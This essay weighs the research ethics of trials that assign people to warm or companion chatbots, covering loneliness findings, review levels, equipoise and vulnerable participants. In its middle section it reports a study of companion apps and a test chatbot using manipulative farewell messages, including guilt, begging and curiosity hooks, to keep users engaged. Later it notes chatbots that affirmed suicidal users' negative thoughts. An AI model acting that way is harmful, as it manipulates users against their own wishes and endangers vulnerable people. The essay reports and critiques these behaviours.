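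Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam's messages showed substantially more empathy than the students' did, so a lack of supportive language doesn't seem to explain why Sam failed to reduce loneliness. But the students showed less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to care for someone else, which a chatbot gives them little chance to do. A more mundane explanation is that a fellow student might also become an actual friend, and some of the pairs exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for an extra week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam and 3% of those who had the journal.

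De Freitas has raised two doubts about this trial. The human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and it was unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. Li answers the second doubt in an interview, saying that the team built memory into Sam. The first doubt remains, because even a short meeting may make a stranger feel like an acquaintance. Students are also surrounded by possible friends, and UBC quotes the senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, as saying chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people such as the elderly.

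Some experiments have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. De Freitas describes one, conducted with other colleagues, in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The relief recurred during a week of daily use but did not build up across sessions. Timing may explain part of the difference from the other trials, because Li and colleagues measured loneliness the day after the two weeks ended, while a measurement right after a conversation would catch a temporary lift.

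A six-week trial that De Freitas also cites is harder to reconcile with those results. College students given a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students given nothing, and felt more connected to their university. Some of this benefit could come from taking part in any wellbeing program. Li and colleagues avoided that problem by giving their comparison group a daily task. A chatbot built for wellness may also work better than one built to be a friend.

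### Heavy use and loneliness

The 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI had nine groups, one for each combination of three formats (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) and three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal and open-ended).

In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although these advantages disappeared with long daily use. They also reported that personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. These differences were all small, and a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use.

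A weakness in the March analysis may explain the change. When Fang and colleagues compared the groups, they adjusted for how many minutes a day each person used the chatbot. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56, and those with the engaging voice 6.16. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual than someone who talked for ten minutes. An analysis that matches these two people on time no longer compares the similar groups that random assignment created. The revised result is the one to use, whether or not this explains the change.

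Both versions report that heavy users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but this is only a correlation. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have a strong bond with a chatbot. After the first week, the average dependence score was only 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app.

Researchers can test more directly whether AI use makes people lonelier by taking AI away from a random half of its users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid participants to give up AI and installed software that blocked more than thirty assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10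 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

This is some of the best evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, but it has little to do with emotional relationships. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote afterward that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked AI. Chatbots may therefore make people lonelier by replacing the small everyday requests they would otherwise make of each other.

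The results also don't fit well with the idea that long daily use makes people lonely. People who spent more time on ChatGPT each day did not benefit more from giving it up, although people who had had their accounts for longer did. One limitation of the trial is that participants knew how long they had to abstain and may have expected to feel better for it. The later result is also less reliable than the first, because about 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with about 66% of the one-day group.

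### Messages that keep people from leaving

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often companion apps respond manipulatively when users say goodbye, and how well those responses work. They first had GPT-4o pose as a user and say goodbye 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. (The abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match the counts for each app.) The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used any.

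The team then tested the tactics on people. In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell message and received one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
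|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Mentions having one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Judging by questionnaires, the hint that Jessie had something more to say worked by making people curious, while the other tactics drew replies partly by making them angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one person reassured Jessie when it kept begging them to stay.

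In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. So the tactic doesn't require much of a relationship, and the extra time it produces is not a sign of attachment. Guilt may work better on people who have known a chatbot for months, but these experiments could not test that.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange instead of taking part in one. The begging and grabbing replies made them much more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others. The hint, which had kept people longest, had no such effect, so a company that wanted to hold people's attention would gain most by using the hint, the tactic people object to least.

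De Freitas and colleagues learned from Reddit that some participants were unhappy about the first experiment. People there called Jessie clingy, whiny and possessive. One wrote that the conversation reminded them of a former girlfriend who threatened suicide if they left, and of another who had hit them in the face. The researchers cite these reactions as their reason for running the third experiment, which measured risks to companies, including lost customers and legal liability.

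### What protections the researchers reported

The researchers differ widely in how much detail they give about how they protected participants, and Kirk and colleagues give the most. Their participants gave informed consent, could press a button to report harm during any conversation, and received educational material every week. At the end, Kirk and colleagues explained the purpose of the study and gave participants resources about relationships with AI. They also report that 93.2% of participants agreed they had enjoyed the study.

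Guingrich and Graziano obtained informed consent and asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying. They waited until the final interview to ask permission to collect the conversations, because people might have talked differently if they knew someone would read them. De Freitas and colleagues state that an ethics board approved all their studies. They paid participants extra for staying longer with Jessie, but did not tell them beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money.

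| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Ethics approval | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, plus 1,506 in a separate trial | Four weeks, or one session | Colder chatbots | Oxford department and UK AI Security Institute | Consent, harm button, weekly resources, closing explanation |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 28 days | Typing and open-ended topics, with no group that went without a chatbot | WCG, an outside board | Consent, removal of personal details |
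| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 21 days | Word games | Princeton | Consent, advice not to share sensitive details |
| Li and colleagues | 296 first-year students | 14 days | Texting a student, or a journal | No details in UBC's account | No details in UBC's account |
| De Freitas and colleagues, live chats | 1,161 and 1,160 US adults | One session of 5 or 15 minutes, and up to 10 more | A neutral goodbye | A board they do not name | Conversations kept private |

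The papers tend to leave out what would have made the researchers intervene. Guingrich and Graziano warned participants that they might have to leave the study if they did their daily task on fewer than four days in a week. They mention no similar rule for distressed participants, although they had asked everyone about mental health conditions. Kirk and colleagues write that they monitored welfare continuously, but their main text gives no score or event that would have led them to withdraw a participant. It refers readers to a supplement for the full ethics procedure.

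The papers also give little information about adverse events. Kirk and colleagues report that people used the harm button only for technical problems, but the button would miss anyone who gradually became sadder and didn't think to report it. Guingrich and Graziano give no count of adverse events. De Freitas and colleagues quote the complaints on Reddit but do not say whether they asked their other participants about distress, and they do not mention a debriefing in their description of the procedure.

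The papers also don't make clear what participants knew when they agreed to take part. Kirk and colleagues write that people gave informed consent, as do Guingrich and Graziano, but neither paper's main text quotes what the team told participants about the purpose or the risks. Some of what happened to participants is still unpublished. In the British trial, for example, people had weekly conversations about whether they were willing to continue with the study, and Kirk and colleagues are saving those results for another paper.

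Few of the researchers followed up with people much later. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants about their social health and continued use of the chatbot four weeks later. Kirk and colleagues asked people in their month-long trial whether they expected to miss the chatbot, but do not report checking later whether those people did.

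## Is the risk small enough for light review?

Under the Common Rule, some studies need almost no review, some need the approval of one experienced reviewer, and the rest go to a meeting of the full ethics board. The level of review depends largely on how much harm a study might do, so someone has to judge how risky it is to spend a month talking to a friendly chatbot. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best test case because its results are the most detailed, although it took place in Britain and American rules did not apply to it.

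### The three levels of review

The Common Rule exempts several categories of studies, which then need little or no review. The category most relevant to chatbot experiments covers "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree in advance to take part.

In expedited review, the board's chair or one or more experienced members evaluate the study on behalf of the whole board. According to HHS, they must apply the same approval criteria as the full board, including the requirements for informed consent. They can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject one.

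To qualify for light review, a study must be minimal risk, and UC Riverside's *Tip Sheet* (2019) adds that all the study's procedures must fall into categories on a federal list. HHS warns researchers not to assume a procedure is minimal risk just because it is on the list, so the reviewer has to judge the particular study.

Studies that don't qualify for either of these routes go to the full board. The main practical difference is that more kinds of people examine the plan. A single reviewer might know a lot about questionnaires and nothing about companion chatbots, while the full board also includes nonscientists and people from outside the institution.

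### Can a chatbot experiment be exempt?

The Social Security Administration's version of the Common Rule defines benign interventions as "brief in duration, harmless, painless, not physically invasive" and unlikely to have "a significant adverse lasting impact on the subjects." Researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are very mild: playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and splitting a small amount of cash with someone else.

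An advisory committee proposed ten questions for applying the exemption, and HHS (2017) published them with worked examples. The questions are recommendations, not law, but they can be used to test a chatbot experiment against each of the exemption's conditions. Any conversation is painless and not physically invasive, so four conditions remain to be checked.

| Condition | One ten-minute chat | Four weeks of weekday chats |
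|---|---|---|
| Brief | Yes | No |
| Harmless | Probably, with an ordinary chatbot | Disputed |
| No significant lasting harm | Probably | Unknown |
| Not offensive or embarrassing | Depends on what the chatbot writes | Depends on what the chatbot writes |

The committee thinks a brief intervention should take no more than a few hours and happen on a single day. In one of its examples, researchers play music every night for two weeks to nursing home patients who have agreed to it. The committee considers the music benign but would not exempt the study, because two weeks is not brief.

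A month-long chatbot trial fails for the same reason. The daily conversations in the British trial totaled only 100 to 200 minutes per person, which might have passed as a few hours if they had all taken place on one day. But spreading the conversations over a month seems to matter with chatbots, since a month of warm conversations had effects in the research by Kirk and colleagues that a single session did not.

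Their single-session trial is also good evidence that a short chat does no lasting harm. The chatbot's warmth had made no difference to participants' emotional or social health when they answered questions a month later. Such a study would keep its exemption even with the follow-up survey, because the committee's time limit applies to the intervention, not to collecting data about it.

A lasting effect is harder to rule out after a month of conversation. People will disagree about whether it is harmful to become more interested in AI companionship or more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. The researchers have not reported whether those changes lasted.

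A short chat can still fail the other conditions. In one of the committee's examples, students use a simulated dating app, and a researcher posing as a prospective date eventually rejects each of them. The students know in advance that the researchers are withholding something, but the committee would still refuse the exemption because many students would feel ashamed or humiliated.

The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues with the chatbot Jessie raises a similar problem. It lasted less than half an hour, but Jessie's attempts to stop people leaving reminded one person of an abusive relationship. The researchers may not have foreseen that reaction, but anyone repeating the experiment now would have reason to expect some people to find it offensive. An ethics board approved the original study, so the researchers may never have relied on the exemption.

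Saved conversations also create a privacy risk, because people who talk to a chatbot about their emotional lives may well write things they would not want an employer to read. If researchers can identify the participants and a leak could damage someone's reputation, the study needs a limited review of its privacy protections, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3)*.

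A ten-minute chat with an ordinary assistant can therefore be exempt, but a four-week trial cannot, at least on the committee's reading. One reviewer can approve the longer trial only if it is minimal risk.

### Is a friendly chatbot part of daily life?

The main argument for classing chatbot trials as minimal risk under the daily-life standard is that many people already talk to warm chatbots. In the survey before the British trial, a third of participants said they had used AI for company or support, so a trial may add little to what people would encounter anyway. A trial may even be safer than ordinary use, which has none of the trial's safeguards.

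The same survey also gives evidence against this argument. Only 8% of participants had used AI for company or support every week, and 4% every day, so the trial's weekday conversations were not part of ordinary life for most of them. The survey dates from spring 2025, however, and such use may be more common now.

Even if everyone talked to chatbots daily, the risk wouldn't necessarily be small. Smoking is common, but no sensible board would classify a study that assigned people to smoke for a month as minimal risk. WCG's *defining minimal risk in clinical research* notes that medical researchers often call a study minimal risk because its procedures are common and rarely cause severe complications, but that this does not satisfy the regulatory definition. WCG's board approved the trial by MIT and OpenAI, so the company's own guidance rules out arguing that such a trial is minimal risk simply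 because chatbot use is common.

Common use is still somewhat relevant, because the definition refers to what people "ordinarily" encounter. A board doesn't worry much about the drive to the laboratory, since most people accept the risks of driving every day. If nearly everyone comes to have a warm chatbot, its risks might become ordinary in the same way. But then companies could weaken the protection of research participants just by selling more chatbots. It seems better to ask whether a trial is likely to make people sadder or more dependent than ordinary life does. By that test, the average results look mild. A warm chatbot raised separation distress by about 6 points out of 100, and many people feel worse than that when a friend moves away.

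The regulation also doesn't specify whose daily life counts. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* gives the example of seriously ill people, whose ordinary days may include invasive procedures. If their own lives are the standard, researchers can do things to them that would count as risky for anyone else. UCSF's *Tip Sheet* avoids this by using the daily life of the general population, and the University of Washington's *minimal risk* page also adopts what it calls an absolute standard.

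The choice would matter a great deal for a trial that recruited people who already spend hours a day with Replika. If a board compared the trial's risks with those of the participants' own lives, it could treat their existing distress as normal and give less scrutiny to risks for the people with the most to lose. An absolute standard, which compares the trial's harm with what most people encounter, is safer, but the board would still have to estimate the harm to these particular participants.

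### What averages can hide

The British trial found that warmth made no average difference to emotional health. This is reassuring about most people, but a few could have become much worse without moving the average much. Suppose one in a hundred of the roughly 800 people who had warm chatbots, or about eight people, became worse by two standard deviations, which is a very large change. The group's average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the trial's margin of error of 0.05.

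There are some signs that reactions vary this much. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average dependence score after a week was only 1.45 out of 5, but the standard deviation was 0.73, which is possible only if some people scored above 2.5. The low average therefore describes some participants poorly. These people may have been prone to dependence before the trial, so their scores don't show that the chatbot harmed them.

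A Stanford study of people who use Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, suggests that AI companions may reinforce loneliness in people with few social ties (ICT&Health, *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*, 2026). Kirk and colleagues caution that they studied the general population, and that reports of mental health crises show that more vulnerable users can be seriously harmed.

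A board should therefore not classify a trial as minimal risk based on average results alone. It also needs to know who might react badly, how likely the trial is to enroll them, and whether anyone would notice the reaction.

### Counting the extra cases

Kirk and colleagues did try to look beyond the averages. They counted how many participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and then calculated a number needed to harm:

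number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share of the exposed group showing the pattern − share of the comparison group showing it)

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that roughly 25% of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with cold ones.

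The trial itself probably led about 35 people to show a pattern that its authors regard as a sign of dependency. That is one extra case for every 23 of the roughly 800 people who had warm chatbots.

That estimate is very uncertain. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and obtained a p-value of 0.025. A conventional test, which looks for a change in either direction, would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The result is compatible with anything from almost no extra cases to about 70.

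The effect looks larger when people also discuss their emotions. Kirk and colleagues compared participants who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to those who debated policy with a cold one. The number needed to harm was 11, and the evidence was stronger (p = 0.002). Only about half of the 800 people discussed emotional topics, so the calculation applies to about 400 people and gives about 36 extra cases. These should not be added to the earlier 35, because the two estimates cover many of the same people.

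How much these cases matter depends on how they were defined. Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one in weekly separation distress and one in daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. A person had the pattern if their distress was rising and their ratings were falling, however small the changes were. Someone whose distress rose from 10 to 12 out of 100 while their ratings fell from 80 to 79 would count just as much as someone who had become miserable and couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot.

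The statistical method also pulls each person's estimated trend toward the average for all participants. Separation distress was rising on average, so people whose own answers showed no clear trend could easily be classified as wanting the chatbot more. This may help explain why the pattern was so common, appearing in 23% of participants overall and about a fifth of those with chatbots designed to be emotionally distant. The largest group, 45.2%, came to both like and want the chatbot more.

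The pattern is therefore not a diagnosis, and 35 extra cases of it are nothing like 35 extra cases of depression. The classification doesn't measure whether anyone slept badly, neglected their work or saw less of their friends. Still, a board considering a similar trial shouldn't ignore the number, because if even a few of these people were in the early stages of a real dependence, the trial helped to cause it.

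### Attachment, addiction or neither

Psychologists disagree about whether bonds with chatbots amount to attachment or addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form personally meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but conclude that the studies do not demonstrate either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. They also conclude that people's involvement varies widely.

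De Freitas takes the opposite view, arguing that users of companion chatbots show all four established markers of attachment: they try to stay close to the chatbot, they are distressed when they lose it, they turn to it for comfort, and it gives them the security to go out and do other things. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

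De Freitas admits that the evidence is weakest for the fourth marker. The Replika findings also come from people who had chosen a companion app and kept using it. ChatGPT users who were asked the same question about closeness ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. Strong attachment may well exist among devoted companion app users but be rare among people who are paid to join a trial.

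Some of the evidence for addiction comes from people's own accounts. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study that compared 334 online posts with six components of behavioral addiction, such as conflict and relapse. Some people couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one reported chest pain when not chatting with AI. These accounts are worrying, but people who write about their addiction online are not a typical sample, so the posts can't show how common such problems are.

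*People are not becoming “AIholic”* warns against repeating earlier moral panics about new technology. It argues that heavy use alone does not justify calling a behavior addictive, and that the label requires convincing evidence of harms such as negative consequences and impaired control. Some of Kirk and colleagues' results also fit addiction poorly. Larger doses of an addictive substance typically make dependence worse, but their warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy use may harm people mainly by replacing healthier activities.

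Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure these bonds. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence, but only three measured it as an emotional relationship, while the other five used frameworks designed for addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some scales may fail to distinguish needing a chatbot emotionally from relying on it to get things done. For example, a student who panics when ChatGPT goes down the night before a deadline is dependent on it but probably not emotionally attached to it.

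The studies are also weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 22 empirical studies of conversational AI and rated the evidence from 16 as lower-leverage and from the other six as moderate. A review of such evidence would probably not find attachment or addiction demonstrated even if they exist. The conclusion that neither has been shown is therefore a poor reason to assume that a trial is safe.

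### What this means for the level of review

If the bonds are true attachments, much of the risk comes at the end of a trial, when participants lose the chatbot. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that they may grieve, because some of them will have had a real relationship with it. If the bonds are closer to addiction, the risk may continue after the trial, because participants may find a similar chatbot. A review board would then want to know about participants' history of addiction and have someone check on them later.

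A study may need more than a single reviewer even if the bonds are neither disordered nor harmful, because the Common Rule's definition of minimal risk covers discomfort as well as harm. UC Riverside also counts feeling upset as a risk. Grief isn't a disorder, but a study likely to cause it would need careful review. Attachment isn't automatically harmful, and De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can be beneficial. Boards therefore don't have to wait for psychologists to settle the dispute over these bonds. They need to estimate how many participants are likely to become upset, how upset they will be, and for how long.

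The advisory committee wrote that the exemption for benign interventions is for research where a board's review is "likely to add little" protection. A board could add a good deal of protection to a month-long chatbot trial by asking, for example, which applicants the researchers will turn away and what questionnaire score would make them contact someone.

Expedited review seems defensible for a study in which a sample of the general adult population uses an ordinary assistant for a month, because the average results were mild. The case for full board review is much stronger when researchers combine a warm chatbot with emotional topics, as in the comparison that gave a number needed to harm of 11, or when they recruit isolated people. Full board review may take a few weeks longer, but that delay is acceptable when nobody knows how the most vulnerable participants will react.

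### Who approved the main trials

WCG, a commercial ethics board, approved the trial by MIT and OpenAI. The British trial went through a university committee and a government institute's internal process. Kirk and colleagues do not say in their main text how risky either British body considered the trial.

Commercial boards are controversial because they charge for reviewing studies. A board that often refuses studies or demands expensive changes may lose customers to a more lenient competitor, so it has a financial reason to approve them. The Common Rule keeps members with a conflict of interest out of a review, but that does little about a conflict that affects the whole business.

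University committees have conflicts of interest too. Their members review colleagues' work, and their institutions want grants and publications. An outside board has less reason to care whether a particular study succeeds. When a university collaborates with the company whose product is being tested, there is some reason to have neither of them judge the risk. Both bodies that approved the British trial, however, belong to institutions that employ its authors, although neither institution sells chatbots.

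None of this shows that any of these reviewers was too lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell, because a paper usually reports that a board approved a study without explaining why. Researchers could make this much easier to judge by publishing the risk level the board assigned, its reasons, and any changes it required.

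## Is it fair to assign people to a chatbot built to foster attachment, and which people?

A board that approves a trial has judged its overall risks reasonable, but random assignment exposes some participants to more risk than others. The British trial randomly assigned people to a warm or a cold chatbot. If researchers already suspect that the warm chatbot is worse for people, they need to justify giving it to anyone.

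### Equipoise

Medical researchers faced this problem first. A doctor owes each patient the best available treatment, but in a randomized trial treatments are assigned at random. The usual defense is equipoise, real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better for participants. If nobody knows which treatment is better, a doctor who leaves the choice to chance isn't knowingly giving any patient the worse one.

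The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman gave the idea its standard form in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). His test is whether the expert community disagrees about which treatment is better. A doctor who favors one treatment may still enroll patients, as long as competent colleagues favor the other and the trial is good enough to help settle the dispute. An older view required the individual doctor to have no preference. Freedman thought hardly any trial would ever finish under that rule, because a hunch or a few early results could give the doctor a preference.

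By this test, the British trial was probably fair when it began in April 2025. Kirk and colleagues describe a debate in which some researchers credited companion chatbots with improving mood and reducing loneliness, while others blamed them for dependence and isolation.

Equipoise is harder to claim now that the warm chatbots have raised separation distress without improving emotional health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, also reports that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. This is weak evidence, because only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey and unhappy people may be more likely to keep using a companion.

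In the British trial, 15.8% of participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest chatbot at the end of the month felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. An expert could therefore still doubt that cold chatbots are better overall. But anyone who wants to repeat the trial on similar people should have to explain what they expect to learn that would justify the extra distress.

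Some experiments lacked equipoise. Presumably no expert thinks people benefit when a chatbot begs them not to leave, as Jessie did in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003) that a study can break Freedman's rule and still be ethical. In their view, the rule wrongly applies a doctor's duties to research. Researchers aren't treating their participants, and their duty is instead to avoid exploiting them or exposing them to excessive risk. This view seems even more plausible in psychology, where researchers show people sad films without claiming that the films might benefit them.

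But a chatbot that discusses someone's emotional life every weekday for a month is closer to care than a sad film, and participants may come to rely on it. A lack of equipoise shouldn't automatically rule out such a trial, but the researchers should have to justify it on other grounds.

### The argument from existing exposure

The best alternative justification is that people already use these chatbots. Researchers can argue that assigning people to a product that may be harmful is acceptable if the product is widely used, the trial limits each participant's exposure, and the results will protect others.

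Companion apps have hundreds of millions of users, according to Kirk and colleagues, and ordinary assistants are also getting warmer. Across the 100 models they tested, relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. At that rate, the typical model would go from its 2025 level to the trial setting that produced the most attachment (λ = 0.5) in about seven months. The warmest setting in the trial (λ = 1) was much further from anything most people encounter, so it is harder to justify on the grounds that people would meet similar chatbots anyway.

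The argument that participants would have used a warm chatbot anyway is strongest for those who already talk to one every day, because the trial adds little to what they do. But these people are also the most likely to have a bond that an experiment could damage. The argument is weaker for other participants, because wide use of these chatbots doesn't show that a particular person would have used one.

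Limiting exposure is easier. The British participants had only short conversations, far less contact than a devoted user might have. But the effects of those conversations may continue. Participants given warm chatbots became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, and nobody limits how long they spend with a commercial chatbot once the trial ends.

The knowledge gained does seem valuable. Companies typically train models on people's ratings of single conversations. But the appeal of the warm chatbots in the British trial faded over the month, which only a trial lasting weeks could have shown, so ratings from a first conversation exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

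One objection is that participants bear the risk while other people get the benefit. This is true of much research, and adults may volunteer for it if they understand that arrangement. But here the trial may also turn some participants into the kind of user it is meant to protect. Someone who had never considered an AI companion might finish the month wanting one.

Companies could also use the results to make users more attached to their chatbots. They could learn from Kirk and colleagues, for example, to make a chatbot moderately warm but no warmer. This drawback is real but probably small, since a large company can learn the same thing from its own users. Regulators, parents and outside scientists can't, so they gain most from a published trial. If only the company sees the results, there is little basis for arguing that the research protects others.

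### Paid volunteers and the lonely people among them

Most of the trials have recruited adults from paid online panels such as Prolific. These participants usually start without a bond with a companion chatbot, so they have relatively little to lose. But studying them reveals little about the devoted users people worry about most.

Payment can make it harder for participants to stop using a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano paid a base of $110 for the full study, plus a weekly bonus of $5 for five days with Replika or the word games, $7 for six and $10 for all seven. The bonuses are small, but they reward people for talking to Replika even on days when it makes them feel worse. Researchers could avoid this by paying the full bonus to anyone who takes a break because they are upset.

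Recruiting from a general panel doesn't keep vulnerable people out. Guingrich and Graziano counted 31 in their Replika group. In their main text, Kirk and colleagues mention turning away only people who failed attention and engagement checks. In practice, researchers often can't avoid including lonely or depressed people, but they can choose whether to do so knowingly.

Screening out people with a diagnosis can still leave vulnerable people in a study. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) recruited 102 Australian adults who already used role-play companions, and excluded anyone who had a serious mental health condition or was in psychiatric treatment. Based on questionnaires, 45 of the 102 still fell into groups with raised anxiety, loneliness or depression, and 23 people had high scores on all three.

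Deng and colleagues then had everyone talk to characters on a purpose-built platform for one week and go without them for another. In one group of ten mildly distressed people, depression scores fell in the first week and rose again in the second. If this pattern is real, distressed people may be worst off when a trial ends, and researchers who exclude them would miss this.

But the evidence for it is weak. The study had no comparison group, and people chosen for high scores often score lower the next time anyway. Deng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.040 for the later rise, but their test statistic (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, so the rise could easily be chance.

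It is also unclear whom a cautious researcher should screen out. In the Replika trial, people who scored higher on loneliness at the start were no more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike (a correlation of 0.03), but those who said they wanted company or support at that moment were considerably more likely to (0.40). People who saw Replika as humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships. Screening applicants with a loneliness scale might therefore exclude the wrong people.

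Recruiting distressed people is much easier to defend when the chatbot is supposed to help them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial in British and American adults who had been through a breakup. The researchers gave one group a single session with a chatbot designed to reduce distress and the other group only questionnaires, so they assigned nobody to a chatbot they expected to make them worse.

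If researchers expect a chatbot to increase attachment, it would be sensible to test it first on people who are well, as drug developers often do. If a month with a moderately warm chatbot has no lasting ill effects on the general public, researchers could then recruit lonely people openly, with closer monitoring. Excluding lonely people permanently would leave them to discover the effects of these products on their own, though they may have the most to gain or lose.

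### People at risk of suicide

The case for excluding people at risk of suicide is much stronger because the possible harm is so severe. The steering vector that made the British chatbots warmer also made them more sycophantic, and agreeing with someone who is expressing hopelessness is dangerous. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) note in *I am here for you* that in widely publicized cases of adolescents who died by suicide, the chatbots had used intimate and highly affirming language and sometimes agreed with the user's negative thoughts.

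Role-play is another problem. A participant in the most distressed group on Deng and colleagues' platform asked a character based on Walter White, from the television series *Breaking Bad*, about choosing between death and prison. The chatbot stayed in character and chose death. Deng and colleagues warn that such a system can't reliably distinguish role-play from a question about real life.

Excluding these people leaves a serious gap, because no trial will show which style of chatbot is safest for them. But researchers can learn a good deal without assigning a suicidal person to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. They can test chatbots on simulated users and study past conversations. Clinicians could also run trials of chatbots designed to connect people with human help.

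Researchers who want to exclude people at risk of suicide also have to ask about it, and many common questionnaires have no question about it. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, ends with an item about suicide and self-harm, but Deng and colleagues used the PHQ-8, which omits that item. *Brief Web-Based Psychological Intervention for Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese Adolescents* also left it out, on the grounds that it was too sensitive for screening in schools. None of the four scales Kirk and colleagues used to measure wellbeing includes a question about suicide either.

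Leaving out the question makes a study easier to run, because no one has to respond quickly to a worrying answer, but it doesn't make the participants safer. A research team that can't respond to such an answer probably shouldn't be running a month of emotional conversations.

### Children and teenagers

Children can't give informed consent to research on their own, so researchers usually need permission from a parent or guardian and the child's own agreement, called assent. Under HHS rules, a child who merely fails to object hasn't assented. When a study offers the child no direct benefit, the rules generally allow only minimal risk, or slightly more if the study concerns a disorder or condition the child has. Whether a warm chatbot poses only minimal risk therefore matters even more for children than for adults.

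Kim and colleagues kept exposure very low by having participants read chatbot conversations rather than talk to a chatbot. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each parent gave consent and then received a separate link to pass on to the child, who completed an assent form before starting. Parents and children each read two short conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas in a group project. In one, the chatbot promised always to be there to listen, while in the other it gave similar advice but explained that AI doesn't have feelings.

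Among those who expressed a view, 66.8% of the children preferred the warm chatbot and 13.8% the plainer one, while the rest liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child chose the warm one less often (53.4%) and the plainer one about twice as often (28.8%). Children who preferred the warm chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the plainer one, averaging 51.3 compared with 44.9 on a scale where 50 is typical and the standard deviation is 10. Their parents also rated their family relationships lower.

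The study took each participant only 15 minutes and provides useful evidence about which children a warm chatbot appeals to, but it can't show whether a month of conversation would make them dependent. The consent process also relied on trust, because researchers who send a link through a parent can't see whether the child felt free to refuse, or even whether it was the child who filled in the form.

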